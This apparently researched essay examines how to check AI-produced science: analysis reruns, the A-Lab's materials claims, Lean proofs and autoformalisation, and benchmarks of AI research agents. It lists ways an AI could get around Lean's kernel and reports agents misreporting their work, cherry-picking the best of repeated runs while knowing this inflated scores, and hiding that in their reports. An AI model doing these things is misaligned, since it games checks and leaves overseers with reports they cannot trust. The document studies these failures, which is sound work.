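Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, found that results varied even between runs with identical settings. They asked six models to analyse twelve years of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, ten times for each combination of settings, for 480 attempts in total. One step was a regression to see whether the reappointment rate varied with the number of appointments. The estimated slopes differed in size and sometimes in sign. Most of the variation came from preparing the data, where the instructions left open details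 such as how to treat a missing department name.

The disagreement was smaller than this may suggest. Most runs found no significant relationship, in line with a human analyst's result, and only a few would have led a reader to a different conclusion. The models also wrote each script in one go, whereas agents can usually inspect and correct their work.

This study automatically checked whether the output files had the right columns, data types and ranges of values. Nearly all the files passed, including many whose numbers differed from the human analyst's. The check helped find broken scripts but gave almost no evidence about which slope was correct.

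Rerunning a saved script is also a different test from giving the model the same prompt again. The script will normally return the same number, while the model may write another script that returns a different number. A paper that includes only the first script hides this variation, even if everything in it is reproducible. Someone who wants a particular answer can also run the agent fifty times and publish the run that best supports it, with complete code.

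These agents are cheap to run, which makes such selection easy but also makes the problem easier to measure. Both studies recommend running an analysis many times and reporting the spread, and Bertran and colleagues also want authors to publish their prompts. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the referee project, the agents' estimates clustered around the human team's own, which suggests that the details the team had left out did not matter much. A published list of choices may still be incomplete. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of the 1,120 choices that Bertran's team recovered did not fit their predefined categories, and in one example such a choice changed the conclusion.

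### The A-Lab's new materials

The disputed results so far came from data that others had collected, but the A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, produces its own. Its robots mix powders, heat them in furnaces and measure the products. In November 2023 its creators reported in *Nature* that in 17 days it had made 41 of the 58 new inorganic compounds it attempted.

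The targets came from computer predictions of which compounds should be stable. To find out whether it had made one, the A-Lab used X-ray diffraction. X-rays scatter from the regularly spaced atoms of a crystal and produce a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged. The automated check worked in stages:

1. A machine-learning model compared the measured peaks with patterns calculated for known and predicted structures, and proposed which compounds were in the powder.
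2. Software adjusted the details of the proposed structures until the calculated pattern matched the measured one as closely as it could. Chemists call this Rietveld refinement. The software also estimated how much of each compound was present.
3. If the target made up more than half of the product, the A-Lab counted a success. Otherwise, it could try another recipe.

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon publicly questioned the results. In 2024 he, Josh Leeman, Leslie Schoop and colleagues published a critique in the journal *PRX Energy*. They examined each reported success and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They judged that the automated refinement was not yet reliable and that about two thirds of the successes were probably known compounds.

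Their main objection concerned disorder. A predicted compound might contain two metals, each with its own fixed positions in the crystal, but in a real sample the metals may share those positions at random, as they do in many alloys. The ordered and disordered versions have the same composition and nearly the same framework of atoms, so their strongest peaks fall in the same places. Often only some extra, weak peaks distinguish the ordered version. Software that fits only the ordered structure can therefore get a reasonable match from a disordered sample. Chemists already knew many of the disordered versions, but the predictions had assumed that every element keeps to its own positions.

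A good match was therefore useful evidence that the powder contained roughly the right elements in roughly the right framework, and it could distinguish the target from most other substances. But where a known disordered version of the compound would have matched about as well, the likelihood ratio was close to 1, so the match was little evidence that the compound was new.

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, accepted that a human expert could refine the data better, but he defended the conclusion that the A-Lab had made its targets. He said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The robots did choose recipes, run experiments and respond to the results with little human help, and the critics did not dispute this. But the team had also claimed new compounds, and working automation was not enough to support that claim. Ding and colleagues similarly conclude that success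 in such a laboratory depends on whether it can identify its products reliably.

Critics could make their case without repeating the syntheses because the A-Lab's team had published the diffraction patterns and the fits. Chemists could compare the curves and ask whether another structure would explain the patterns equally well. They raised doubts within weeks, while the leak in the civil-war data went unnoticed for years. One reason may be that a specialist can see a poor fit at a glance, whereas finding the leak meant tracing how someone had prepared a dataset.

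A stronger automated check would fit both the predicted structure and the disordered alternatives to each pattern, and search the literature for earlier reports of either. If the alternatives fitted equally well, the laboratory could report that it had made a material with the right composition, but that the material had not yet been shown to be new.

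## Machine-checked proofs and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper

The A-Lab's X-ray match left room for a second explanation, but Lean, the program that checks formal mathematical proofs, leaves almost none. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids, with a written proof and a Lean version. OpenAI has proved the theorem, but critics soon noticed that the proof Lean accepted differs in places from the one in the paper.

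### How Lean checks a proof

A small theorem will serve as an example: if x is a real number and x ≥ −1, then x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0. Checking it in Lean takes three steps:

1. Someone writes the theorem in Lean's formal language. Every term in this formal statement has an exact definition, usually from Mathlib, a large shared library of formal mathematics.
2. A person or an AI system writes a proof, often as short commands that tell Lean to factor an expression or split a problem into cases. Lean expands these into a complete proof made of elementary logical steps.
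3. A small program called the kernel tests every step against fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step fails.

If Lean's kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's rules and its three standard axioms. This holds even if the author, human or AI, was careless or dishonest, because the kernel checks every step.

Machine checking is the strongest procedural safeguard in science. A referee may skim a difficult passage, and rerunning code repeats any mistakes in it. A false formal statement can pass the kernel's check only if the kernel has a fault or the axioms are inconsistent, and few mathematicians worry about the axioms. Passing the check is therefore extremely strong evidence that the formal statement is true.

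An AI system rewarded for accepted proofs might, however, find ways to get around the kernel. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes several. One of Lean's debugging options turns kernel checking off. A separate command lets a proof rely on Lean's compiler, which people have shown how to subvert. An author can also add the desired result as an extra axiom, or redefine a term in the statement so that the theorem becomes trivial.

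Lean's developers maintain a tool called Comparator to block these tricks. It requires the submitted statement, and every definition behind it, to match a trusted copy exactly. It allows only the three standard axioms and rechecks the whole proof with the kernel. Users then have to trust only the kernel, Comparator and the sealed environment in which it runs. The kernel could still have a bug, but it is small enough for experts to inspect closely, and independent checkers can test the same proofs.

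### A changed statement and a changed argument

Mathematicians write mostly in ordinary language, so someone has to translate their work into Lean. When an AI system does this, researchers call it autoformalisation. In the terms used earlier, the mathematician's text is the claim and the Lean file is the artefact.

One possible mistake is changing the statement during translation. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a simple example in which an AI system has to translate "there are infinitely many odd numbers" into Lean but writes "prime" instead of "odd". Lean accepts the proof because there are also infinitely many primes, but it has verified a different theorem.

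The AI system can also keep the statement and change the argument. Bastounis and his coauthors gave ChatGPT the small theorem above with this incorrect proof:

- The polynomial has a double root at −1 and a single root at 1.
- It therefore equals (x − 1)(x + 1)².
- Both factors are non-negative when x ≥ −1, so the polynomial is too.

All three lines contain a mistake. The double root is at 1 and the single root is at −1. The factorisation is wrong because at x = 0 the polynomial equals 1, but (x − 1)(x + 1)² equals −1. Also, x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). A square is never negative, and x + 1 is non-negative when x ≥ −1, which proves the theorem.

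They asked ChatGPT to write their argument as a Lean proof that would compile. ChatGPT worked out the correct roots and returned a valid proof, which Lean accepted. The theorem is true, but someone who knew only that Lean had accepted "the proof" might conclude that the original argument was sound.

The argument can change even when the original is correct. In a second example, ChatGPT received a valid proof about symmetric matrices that began with a change of coordinates. The Lean version left out that step and reached the result more directly.

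Eigner and colleagues call a translation statement-faithful if it establishes exactly what the author claimed, and argument-faithful if it also follows the author's reasoning. Statement-faithfulness is enough for someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true, but an author who wants to know whether their own proof works needs both.

### Where OpenAI's two proofs differ

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water move. The prize problem asks, roughly, whether a smooth flow must stay smooth forever. Its official version lists four statements, and proving any one solves the problem. OpenAI proved two, which establish that a smooth outside force can make a smooth flow break down, or "blow up", in finite time.

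Bastounis and colleagues used ChatGPT to look for differences between the written proof, which is more than 120 pages long, and the Lean version. They describe two differences in detail.

The first concerns an estimate in Lemma 8.6, where the proof solves an equation involving a smooth periodic function F and requires a bound on the size of the solution's derivatives. The paper bounds the first m derivatives of the solution using the first m + 4 derivatives of F. The corresponding Lean theorem is weaker because it uses the first m + 5 derivatives of F to reach the same conclusion.

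The extra derivative comes from a cruder calculation. Both proofs split F into waves and add up their contributions:

1. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, a wave of frequency k contributes at most about 1/(1 + |k|)^(m+4).
2. Taking m derivatives of the solution multiplies this by up to (1 + |k|)^m, and solving the equation multiplies it by roughly another 1 + |k|.
3. What remains is about 1/(1 + |k|)³. In two dimensions, the sum over all frequencies is finite if the power is greater than 2, so 3 is enough.

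The Lean proof needs one more derivative because it uses a lemma that works with the fourth power. The paper's estimate therefore looks correct, and the Lean version proves less than the paper states.

The second difference is larger. The paper's argument that two solutions must be the same needs a bound on the effect of pressure. The Lean version proves a different bound, with an additional term, by a different method. The paper's method relies on a cited theorem, while the Lean proof uses a more elementary fact. This may be because proving the cited theorem in Lean would have been more work.

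The Lean proof is complete with the weaker estimate and the altered bound, so neither difference casts doubt on the blow-up theorem. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. They argue that Lean has not checked the written proof. A mathematician who wants to reuse the m + 4 estimate in another paper can't cite the Lean version as support and has to check the estimate directly.

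They go too far, however, in writing that autoformalisation "may offer no confidence" in the original argument. That is fair for the polynomial, where ChatGPT replaced a wrong proof with a right one. But a Lean proof that follows most of a written argument is some evidence for the parts it follows. Trying to formalise an argument can also reveal that it doesn't work.

This happened to the mathematician Haruhisa Enomoto, who wrote *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (Enomoto, 2026), a paper on abstract algebra, with several AI systems. In a closing note, he describes asking one of them to formalise nearly the whole paper in Lean. Within a day it had found gaps that several independent AI reviews had missed in two of the arguments. It then repaired both the paper and the Lean proofs.

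Enomoto also caught a changed statement when he compared the first complete Lean version with his manuscript. Parts of the main theorem in Lean still depended on assumptions that were not in the paper, and removing them took another day. The formalisation improved the paper because the changes were visible and someone compared the two texts. If the AI system had silently repaired the gaps only in Lean, the written proofs would still have been wrong.

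### A theorem about translation

Bastounis and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Their proof uses an easy remark with a hidden assumption. Suppose a textbook contains an equation with whole-number coefficients, in the variables n and x₁ to xₖ. The author does the following:

1. Define N as the smallest natural number n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers x₁ to xₖ.
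2. Set r = 1/(N + 1).
3. Remark that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The remark holds for any number r. But if the equation has a solution for every n, then N doesn't exist, and neither does r. For example, x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 always has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0. In such cases, a faithful translator should refuse to translate the remark as a fact about a number.

Lean may not detect the problem. Mathlib has a function that returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses this function sets N to 0 and r to 1, and Lean accepts the remark.

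The translator must therefore determine whether N exists. No algorithm can do this for every such equation once there are nine or more x variables. Mathematicians working on Hilbert's tenth problem discovered that, for any computer program, they can write an equation that has a solution for a given n exactly when the program eventually stops on input n. So N exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program stops on a given input. Deciding whether any given program runs forever on at least one input is even harder.

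The theorem depends on three demanding assumptions:

- The translator must cope with every possible text, including every equation of this kind.
- It must always give an answer, either a faithful translation or a correct statement that none exists.
- A translation is faithful only if everything that the text names really exists.

A translator doesn't have to solve the impossible problem if it sometimes answers "I can't tell," or if it writes "assuming N exists" into the formal statement and leaves readers to judge the assumption. Bastounis and colleagues would probably regard a statement with that assumption as a different claim, though. The theorem doesn't estimate how often AI systems mistranslate real papers. Mathematicians can establish that a particular translation is right, just as programmers regularly prove that particular programs stop even though no method works for all programs.

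### Agreeing on the statement first

For the Navier–Stokes theorem, people only had to get one formal statement right, and they had done so before OpenAI had a proof. Google DeepMind maintains a public collection of formal statements called Formal Conjectures. According to the project's paper, *Formal Conjectures* (2026), OpenAI used the collection's Navier–Stokes statement and changed only technical details such as notation. Anyone can compare the two versions and see whether OpenAI adjusted the statement to suit its proof, which is the same protection that preregistration is supposed to give readers.

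The collection contains 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are open research problems. Its contributors try to catch mistakes in several ways:

- People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every new statement. Outside experts also audited the initial set before its release in May 2025.
- Contributors prove simple facts about new definitions to see whether they behave as expected. More than a third of the statements are tests or supporting results of this sort.
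- AI systems regularly try to prove and disprove the statements, and people inspect the results. An unexpectedly easy proof often means that the statement is wrong.
- If someone settles an open problem in the collection, people check again that the formal statement matches the original.

The project has corrected 291 misformalisations, meaning formal statements that didn't match the intended mathematics.

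| Type of error | Number corrected | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | 140 (48%) | The translator changed the text, for example by omitting a condition |
| Semantic | 103 (35%) | The translator overlooked how Lean defines something; with natural numbers, for example, 2 − 5 equals 0 |
| Implicit convention | 23 (8%) | The source left out a condition that experts take for granted |
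| Reporting | 15 (5%) | The problem had changed as people repeated it in the literature |
| Syntactic | 9 (3%) | The translator misplaced brackets or made a similar slip |
| Mathematical | 1 (0.3%) | The original problem contained an error |

About 87% of the errors came from translating text that was already clear. In one semantic error, a contributor tried to define polynomials with only odd coefficients but forgot that Lean also assigns a coefficient of zero to every power above a polynomial's highest. Zero is even, so no polynomial met the definition, and anyone could have proved almost any claim about "all" such polynomials.

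These corrections show that the review works, but also that mistakes get into the collection. A later audit of 100 statements from an early release, which included solved problems and simple tests, found at least 14 that were unfaithful. Seven differed slightly from the originals but were at least as hard, and four were impossible to prove as written, so neither kind is likely to give anyone false confidence. The other three were weaker than intended, so a proof of one might appear to establish more than it did.

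The formal statement of Erdős Problem 124 contained an error that turned out to be harmless. The problem is one of the many posed by Paul Erdős, which Thomas Bloom began collecting on a website in about 2023, as Boris Alexeev recounts in *Formalization of Erdős problems*. Alexeev took the formal statement from Formal Conjectures and used an AI system called Aristotle to prove it. The statement included an extra assumption that its writers had not intended. A proof that used this assumption would have settled only an easier problem, but Aristotle's proof did not use it, so the same argument also proved the statement without it.

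Even a correct formal statement may cover only part of a problem. An AI system once attempted all 353 Erdős statements then in the collection and settled nine. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, these nine came from seven problems, and the system unambiguously resolved only four of them. In one of the other three, the answer depended on the meaning of "density". The system disproved the claim for one meaning and proved it for another, and the claim remains open for a third.

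Leaving these comparisons to AI systems has worked much less well. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checks for faithfulness. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined the results. Meta reported formalising 56% of the target statements in one book, but one user concluded that none of them was accurate. Lean's kernel could not detect such inaccuracies, because everything it accepted was valid as a formal proof.

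In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process. Colleagues read the proof, explain it to one another and use the result, and they find mistakes along the way. The three doubted that formal verification by computer could replace this process, because nobody would want to read the long, tedious proofs.

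Part of that objection no longer applies to proofs checked in Lean. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and nobody needs to read them all to know that the formal statement follows from the axioms. But someone still has to read the statement, and the work on Formal Conjectures is a social process of much the kind that De Millo and his coauthors described. People also still need to read written proofs, since they may find ideas they can use elsewhere.

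### The manuscripts of October 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI released far more mathematics than experts could read quickly. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published 722 manuscripts on 372 of them. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%. Withdrawals soon reduced the total to 719 manuscripts. According to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge, OpenAI had removed three papers over a sign error and revised more than a dozen others by 8 October. Leech and colleagues regard such repairs as normal in research mathematics.

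Readers can be confident that the formal statements of the 300 main results with Lean versions (the 42% mentioned earlier) are true. They still need to know whether each formal statement matches the claim in its paper, and as of 10 October nobody had confirmed this for the whole release.

For some results, it is easy to check that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. One 199-page paper proves that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. These zeros govern how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's existing definition of the function, so a number theorist can compare it with the paper in minutes. Someone outside OpenAI has also repeated the Lean check. A statement that relies on many newly written definitions takes longer to compare, because a mistake in any of them could change its meaning.

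OpenAI published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the results. In an empirical study, such limited disclosure would be a serious weakness, because readers would want to know how many analyses the researchers had tried. It matters much less for a result with a Lean proof, because the number of failed attempts doesn't affect whether the proof is valid.

The other 58% of the main results depend on written proofs that the kernel has not checked. OpenAI warned in its repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", a warning quoted by Eigner and colleagues. OpenAI had published a much smaller set of results in August. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* stated then that OpenAI staff had helped to formalise the proofs and took responsibility for their correctness.

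A missing Lean version is only weak evidence against a result. As Adamczewski and Bloom point out, a correct proof may use standard theorems that are not yet in Mathlib, and formalising those can take more work than the new argument. The results a paper relies on also matter. Leech and colleagues describe a 62-page proof about equations with fractional solutions that depended on two other new results from the same release, both still unconfirmed when they wrote.

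The number of problems that the model tried matters more for the results without Lean proofs. Suppose, for illustration, that it correctly solved 300 of the 4,000 problems and wrote a convincing but wrong proof for 2% of the remaining 3,700. That would add 74 wrong proofs, so about one in five of the 374 apparent solutions would be mistaken. None of those 74 could be formalized in Lean with a faithful statement unless the model found a valid proof. Without Lean, someone would have to find the mistakes by reading the proofs.

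## Papers by AI research agents with complete run records

Outside mathematics, no program can prove that a paper's conclusion is right. But an AI research agent leaves far more evidence about its work than readers usually get from a human team. It does everything on a computer, so its working folder holds the finished paper, the code, the program logs, and the result files. Some systems also keep a transcript of the agent's commands and the reasoning it wrote between them.

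A complete run record looks like an ideal audit trail. An agent produces one as a by-product of running programs, while laboratories that follow Good Laboratory Practice pay staff to keep comparable records. The idea is older than language models. Ding and colleagues describe Adam, a robot that in 2009 became the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own. The research programme behind Adam logged hypotheses and their origins in a machine-readable form so that people could audit each claim.

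In October 2026 two groups of researchers compared papers by recent agents with the records behind them, and found that the two often disagree.

### Fifteen follow-up papers

For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) worked with ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories. The scientists proposed unpublished follow-ups to 15 papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics, and listed the conditions a good follow-up had to meet. One task was to determine how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails.

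Nine agents attempted all 15 tasks, producing 135 submissions. Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and the full list of conditions, including a rule that every reported number must trace to a log entry. The agents had no time limit, and the researchers relaunched an agent up to five times if it stopped before finishing.

An LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, then graded each submission four times on three sets of criteria, which the benchmark calls gates:

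- Integrity: the paper describes the work that the agent actually did, and its numbers match the logs.
- Completeness: the submission includes all the required files and parts.
- Sufficiency: the work meets the standard that the scientist set.

Under strict grading, a submission passes a gate only if it meets every criterion. Of the 135 submissions, 21 passed the integrity gate. One of these was also complete, and no submission met the scientist's standard, so none passed all three gates. The table shows how many of each agent's 15 submissions passed under strict grading and under a looser rule that requires 90% of the criteria.

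| Agent | Integrity, all criteria | Integrity, 90% | Completeness, 90% | Sufficiency, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 13 | 8 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The strict rule is harsh. A submission faced about 18 integrity criteria on average, so if the criteria were independent, an agent that met each one 95% of the time would meet all 18 only about 40% of the time. Some violations were also small. One paper reported ten random seeds when the agent had run nine. But six of the nine agents failed the looser rule on every submission, which is hard to explain by a few slips.

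Among the 114 submissions that failed on integrity, the most common faults were a mismatch between the paper and its code (90 submissions), numbers that contradicted the evidence (85) and claims of work the agent had not done (68). Fable 5 came close to the scientist's standard on two papers, although none of its submissions met even 90% of the integrity criteria. An agent can apparently produce much of what an expert wants to see while misreporting how it did the work.

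The records also had gaps, even though the researchers had a copy of everything in the folder. In 128 of the 135 submissions, the agent left out or did badly at least one file that the task required, such as a time-stamped plan written before the evaluation runs.

Agents did check their own work, but often badly. Lee and colleagues read the run records of 64 submissions and found 58 in which the agent had accepted its work after too limited a check or despite contrary evidence. In one, Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch script scheduled them at only one. Fable 5 then wrote a program to check that all the runs had finished, using the launch script as the list of runs. The program reported 41 out of 41 complete, even though four of the planned experiments had never been scheduled.

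### Real numbers in the wrong place

Commentators often call failures like these fabrication. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) used the benchmark's public files to check whether that is accurate.

They first went through the judge's verdicts criterion by criterion. Submissions failed 52% of the criteria that compared the paper with the code, 38% of those that traced numbers to their sources, and only about 1% of those meant to catch cruder cheating, such as typing a result into the code instead of computing it.

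They then took 256 numbers from 18 submissions and looked for the source of each by hand. Of these, 45 turned out to be settings or extraction errors. Among the other 211, the annotators judged 158 traceable, because a result file gave that value for the quantity the paper described. They found 47 only as the value of something else, and 6 nowhere. After they corrected for how they had chosen the sample, about four in five of the unsupported numbers existed somewhere in the agent's files. Their examples include:

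- A fidelity of 0.9992, reported for the proposed method, came from a run of the baseline.
- An average over three random seeds was the result from one seed.
- An error of 0.045 was a standard deviation from a different experiment.
- A multiplier of 1.57 for the cost of a quantum circuit matched only a line in a log saying that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

An obvious automatic check is to search the agent's files for every number in the paper. This search found a match for all 158 traceable numbers, but also for 50 of the 53 unsupported ones. Traceable numbers made up 75% of the whole sample and 76% of the numbers that passed the search.

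Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled the numbers in two batches, and the search accepted 95% of the unsupported numbers in one and 87% in the other. Since it accepted essentially every traceable number, its likelihood ratio was about 1.05 (1/0.95) to 1.15 (1/0.87). Finding every figure from a paper in the agent's output is therefore almost no evidence that the figures are in the right place.

The search is weak because the files contain thousands of numbers. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues changed the last digits of 1,351 numbers to make them wrong, 88% still matched a number in the files.

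That result also weakens their conclusion that agents mostly misplace real numbers and seldom invent them. If an agent made up a plausible figure, it would probably match some entry too, and the annotators could have classed it as misplaced. The 1.57 looks like a coincidental match. The 0.9992 is more convincing as a misplaced number, because it is the right sort of quantity and comes from a closely related run. Misattribution is probably common, but "four in five" may overstate it. The six numbers that the annotators found nowhere don't prove invention either, because an agent may compute a value and never save it.

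### Tracing each number to its source

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a stricter checker that contains no AI model. It works as follows:

1. It takes a number from the paper with the words around it, or with the row label, column heading and caption if the number is in a table.
2. It finds every entry in the result files that rounds to that number.
3. It scores each entry by how many words its label and file name share with the number's context in the paper.
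4. It repeats the search for ten decoys, which are slightly different numbers in the same context. For 0.4583, these run from 0.4573 to 0.4593.
5. It certifies the number if the best score is high enough and no decoy scores as well.

One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The checker found 0.87487 in an output file under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits" and certified the reported value. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting, so the checker did not certify the result.

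The checker certified 85 of the sampled numbers, and the annotators judged 78 of those (92%) traceable. The sample deliberately included extra certified numbers. In the second batch, reweighted to represent all the numbers in the papers, about 95% of certified numbers were traceable, compared with roughly two thirds of all numbers. This implies a likelihood ratio of about 9, far higher than that of the simple search. But the estimate rests on only 29 certified numbers, so the true ratio could be below 3.

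The checker certifies only about a quarter of all the numbers. Most of the rest are also traceable, including 19 of the 31 uncertified numbers in the second batch, so a reader who treated every uncertified number as false would usually be wrong. The checker often fails on sentences that report several results, because the words around each number then match its source less closely.

Certification also doesn't show that the experiment was sound. If an agent tests a model on leaked data and correctly copies the accuracy into its paper, the checker should certify it.

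An LLM given the same evidence recognised 95% of the traceable numbers but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted 7. In the data reserved for comparing methods, both accepted 52 of the same numbers, of which 51 were traceable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest letting the checker certify what it can and using the LLM to sort the rest for people to review.

They also recommend that agents insert numbers into papers directly from labelled result files instead of retyping them. This should prevent most copying errors, although an agent could still insert the wrong entry.

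### A second judge

The benchmark's official judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also the agent with the best scores. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the submissions on the same criteria. Claude passed 12 of them on integrity, including 7 that GPT-6 Astra had failed. GPT-6 Astra had passed 6 of the 30, and Claude failed 1 of those.

Each judge was consistent when it regraded a submission, so the difference between them was mostly not random. The second judge was most lenient towards agents from Anthropic, which makes Opus, but with 30 submissions this could easily be chance. The two judges also ran in different software, and nobody checked which was right when they disagreed. The total of 21 passes therefore depends a good deal on the choice of judge.

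The ranking looks more reliable, because both judges and the checker rated OpenAI's agents as the most accurate in their reporting, and the checker has no developer whose agents it might favour. Across the 99 papers it could process, the checker certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but at most 17% of any other agent's.

The official judge rated Opus 5.5's integrity about as highly as Sol's, yet the checker certified only 14% of Opus 5.5's numbers. The judge had only two or three criteria per paper about tracing numbers, so it may have looked at a few headline results, which Opus 5.5 reported correctly, and missed problems elsewhere. Alfaqeeh and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis because they haven't labelled enough of Opus 5.5's numbers to test it. If they are right, an agent can earn a good integrity grade by being careful only with its headline results.

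### Sound engineering and rejected papers

A paper may also report its experiments accurately and still fail to answer its question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two then-unpublished machine-learning papers by human researchers. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' versions as they would a conference submission.

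The agents did all the engineering without help, except that the researchers had to fix a bug in the surrounding software. The agents repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote a single script to reproduce all the results. Kirgis and colleagues read the code and logs and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final papers. On five occasions a helper agent invented or misreported a result, and the main agent caught it each time.

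The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One paper was about "personas" in language models, the characters they can adopt. The other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble its training data. The agent working on the detector tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't help, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a huge leap".

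Rerunning the agent's script should show those signals failing again, but that doesn't support the claim about signals the agent never tried. The agent had raised the same objection in its own final review, that six hand-designed statistics could not show that no signal would work. Throughout the project, the agents mostly answered such criticism by adding caveats instead of designing a better experiment.

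The logs also show when each project went wrong. The agent on the personas question had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although none of their own reviews had recommended acceptance.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which they disclose as a possible bias. The agents had to submit a paper whatever happened, which may have encouraged them to write up a negative result.

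Newer models might do better. In *Into the Unknown*, none of Opus 4.8's submissions passed the integrity gate, while four of the later Opus 5.5's did. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, which passed that gate six times, they found many of the same weaknesses.

### The best of many runs

The agents in that study gave up attractive claims when the evidence contradicted those claims. Agents that had to beat a numerical score behaved less well in a test by the research group Epoch AI.

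Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe asking GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a method for improving a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. The baseline was a recent method by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the paper on that method.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training considerably. At similar training times, the gain from the method itself was 15% of the human method's. Sol's method also seems to have copied existing techniques. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

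Both agents nevertheless reported scores that overstated how well their methods worked, because they had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the ones that happened to score well. Suppose a method does nothing, and its score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will score about 1.5 points above the average. Someone who reruns the winning program with the same random seed may well get the same high score, so computational reproducibility doesn't protect against this problem. Rerunning it with new seeds would reveal the problem, because the scores would tend to fall back to the average.

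The transcripts show that both agents knew the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). Its final report mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measures, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Both reports described the methods in detail but barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye are unsure how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion, but they say a person would have to check all of the agents' research carefully.

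This test used a single problem. Two newer models did better but still fell short of the human method, even though the paper was probably in their training data. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method but did not disclose this.

### The AI Scientist

The best-known system of this kind is The AI Scientist, from the Japanese company Sakana AI. According to Kirgis and colleagues, its developers submitted three of its papers for blind review at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference in 2025. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand. They described the system in *Nature* in 2026.

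The system's human developers wrote the *Nature* paper, so its acceptance is not evidence about the quality of the papers that the system writes. The workshop result is more relevant, but only one of three papers passed review, and the workshop had lower standards than the main conference. Peer review is also an unreliable test. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same submissions, it found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review.

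In an independent evaluation reported by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, however, Joeran Beel and colleagues (2025) found invented numerical results in the system's manuscripts, and experiments that did not support the stated conclusions. They had examined an earlier version of the system than the one that wrote the workshop papers, so the two findings don't contradict each other. Still, the findings illustrate how different a system's results can look when someone checks its output in detail.

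### Reading the records

Nobody could have found most of these faults from the papers alone. Fable 5's useless training method would have looked like a modest improvement if Epoch AI had not kept the transcripts. The score of 0.9992 given for the new method looked reasonable until someone opened the result files and found that it was the baseline's.

Automated checking of such records can be quick. The agents in *Into the Unknown* took about 1,943 hours to produce their submissions, and the judge took about 63 hours to grade them. Judging the science took more effort. Kirgis and colleagues write that in-depth grading required days of an expert's time, so they studied only two papers. They released the reviews of both papers but detailed logs for only one, because the human researchers' version of the other was not yet public.

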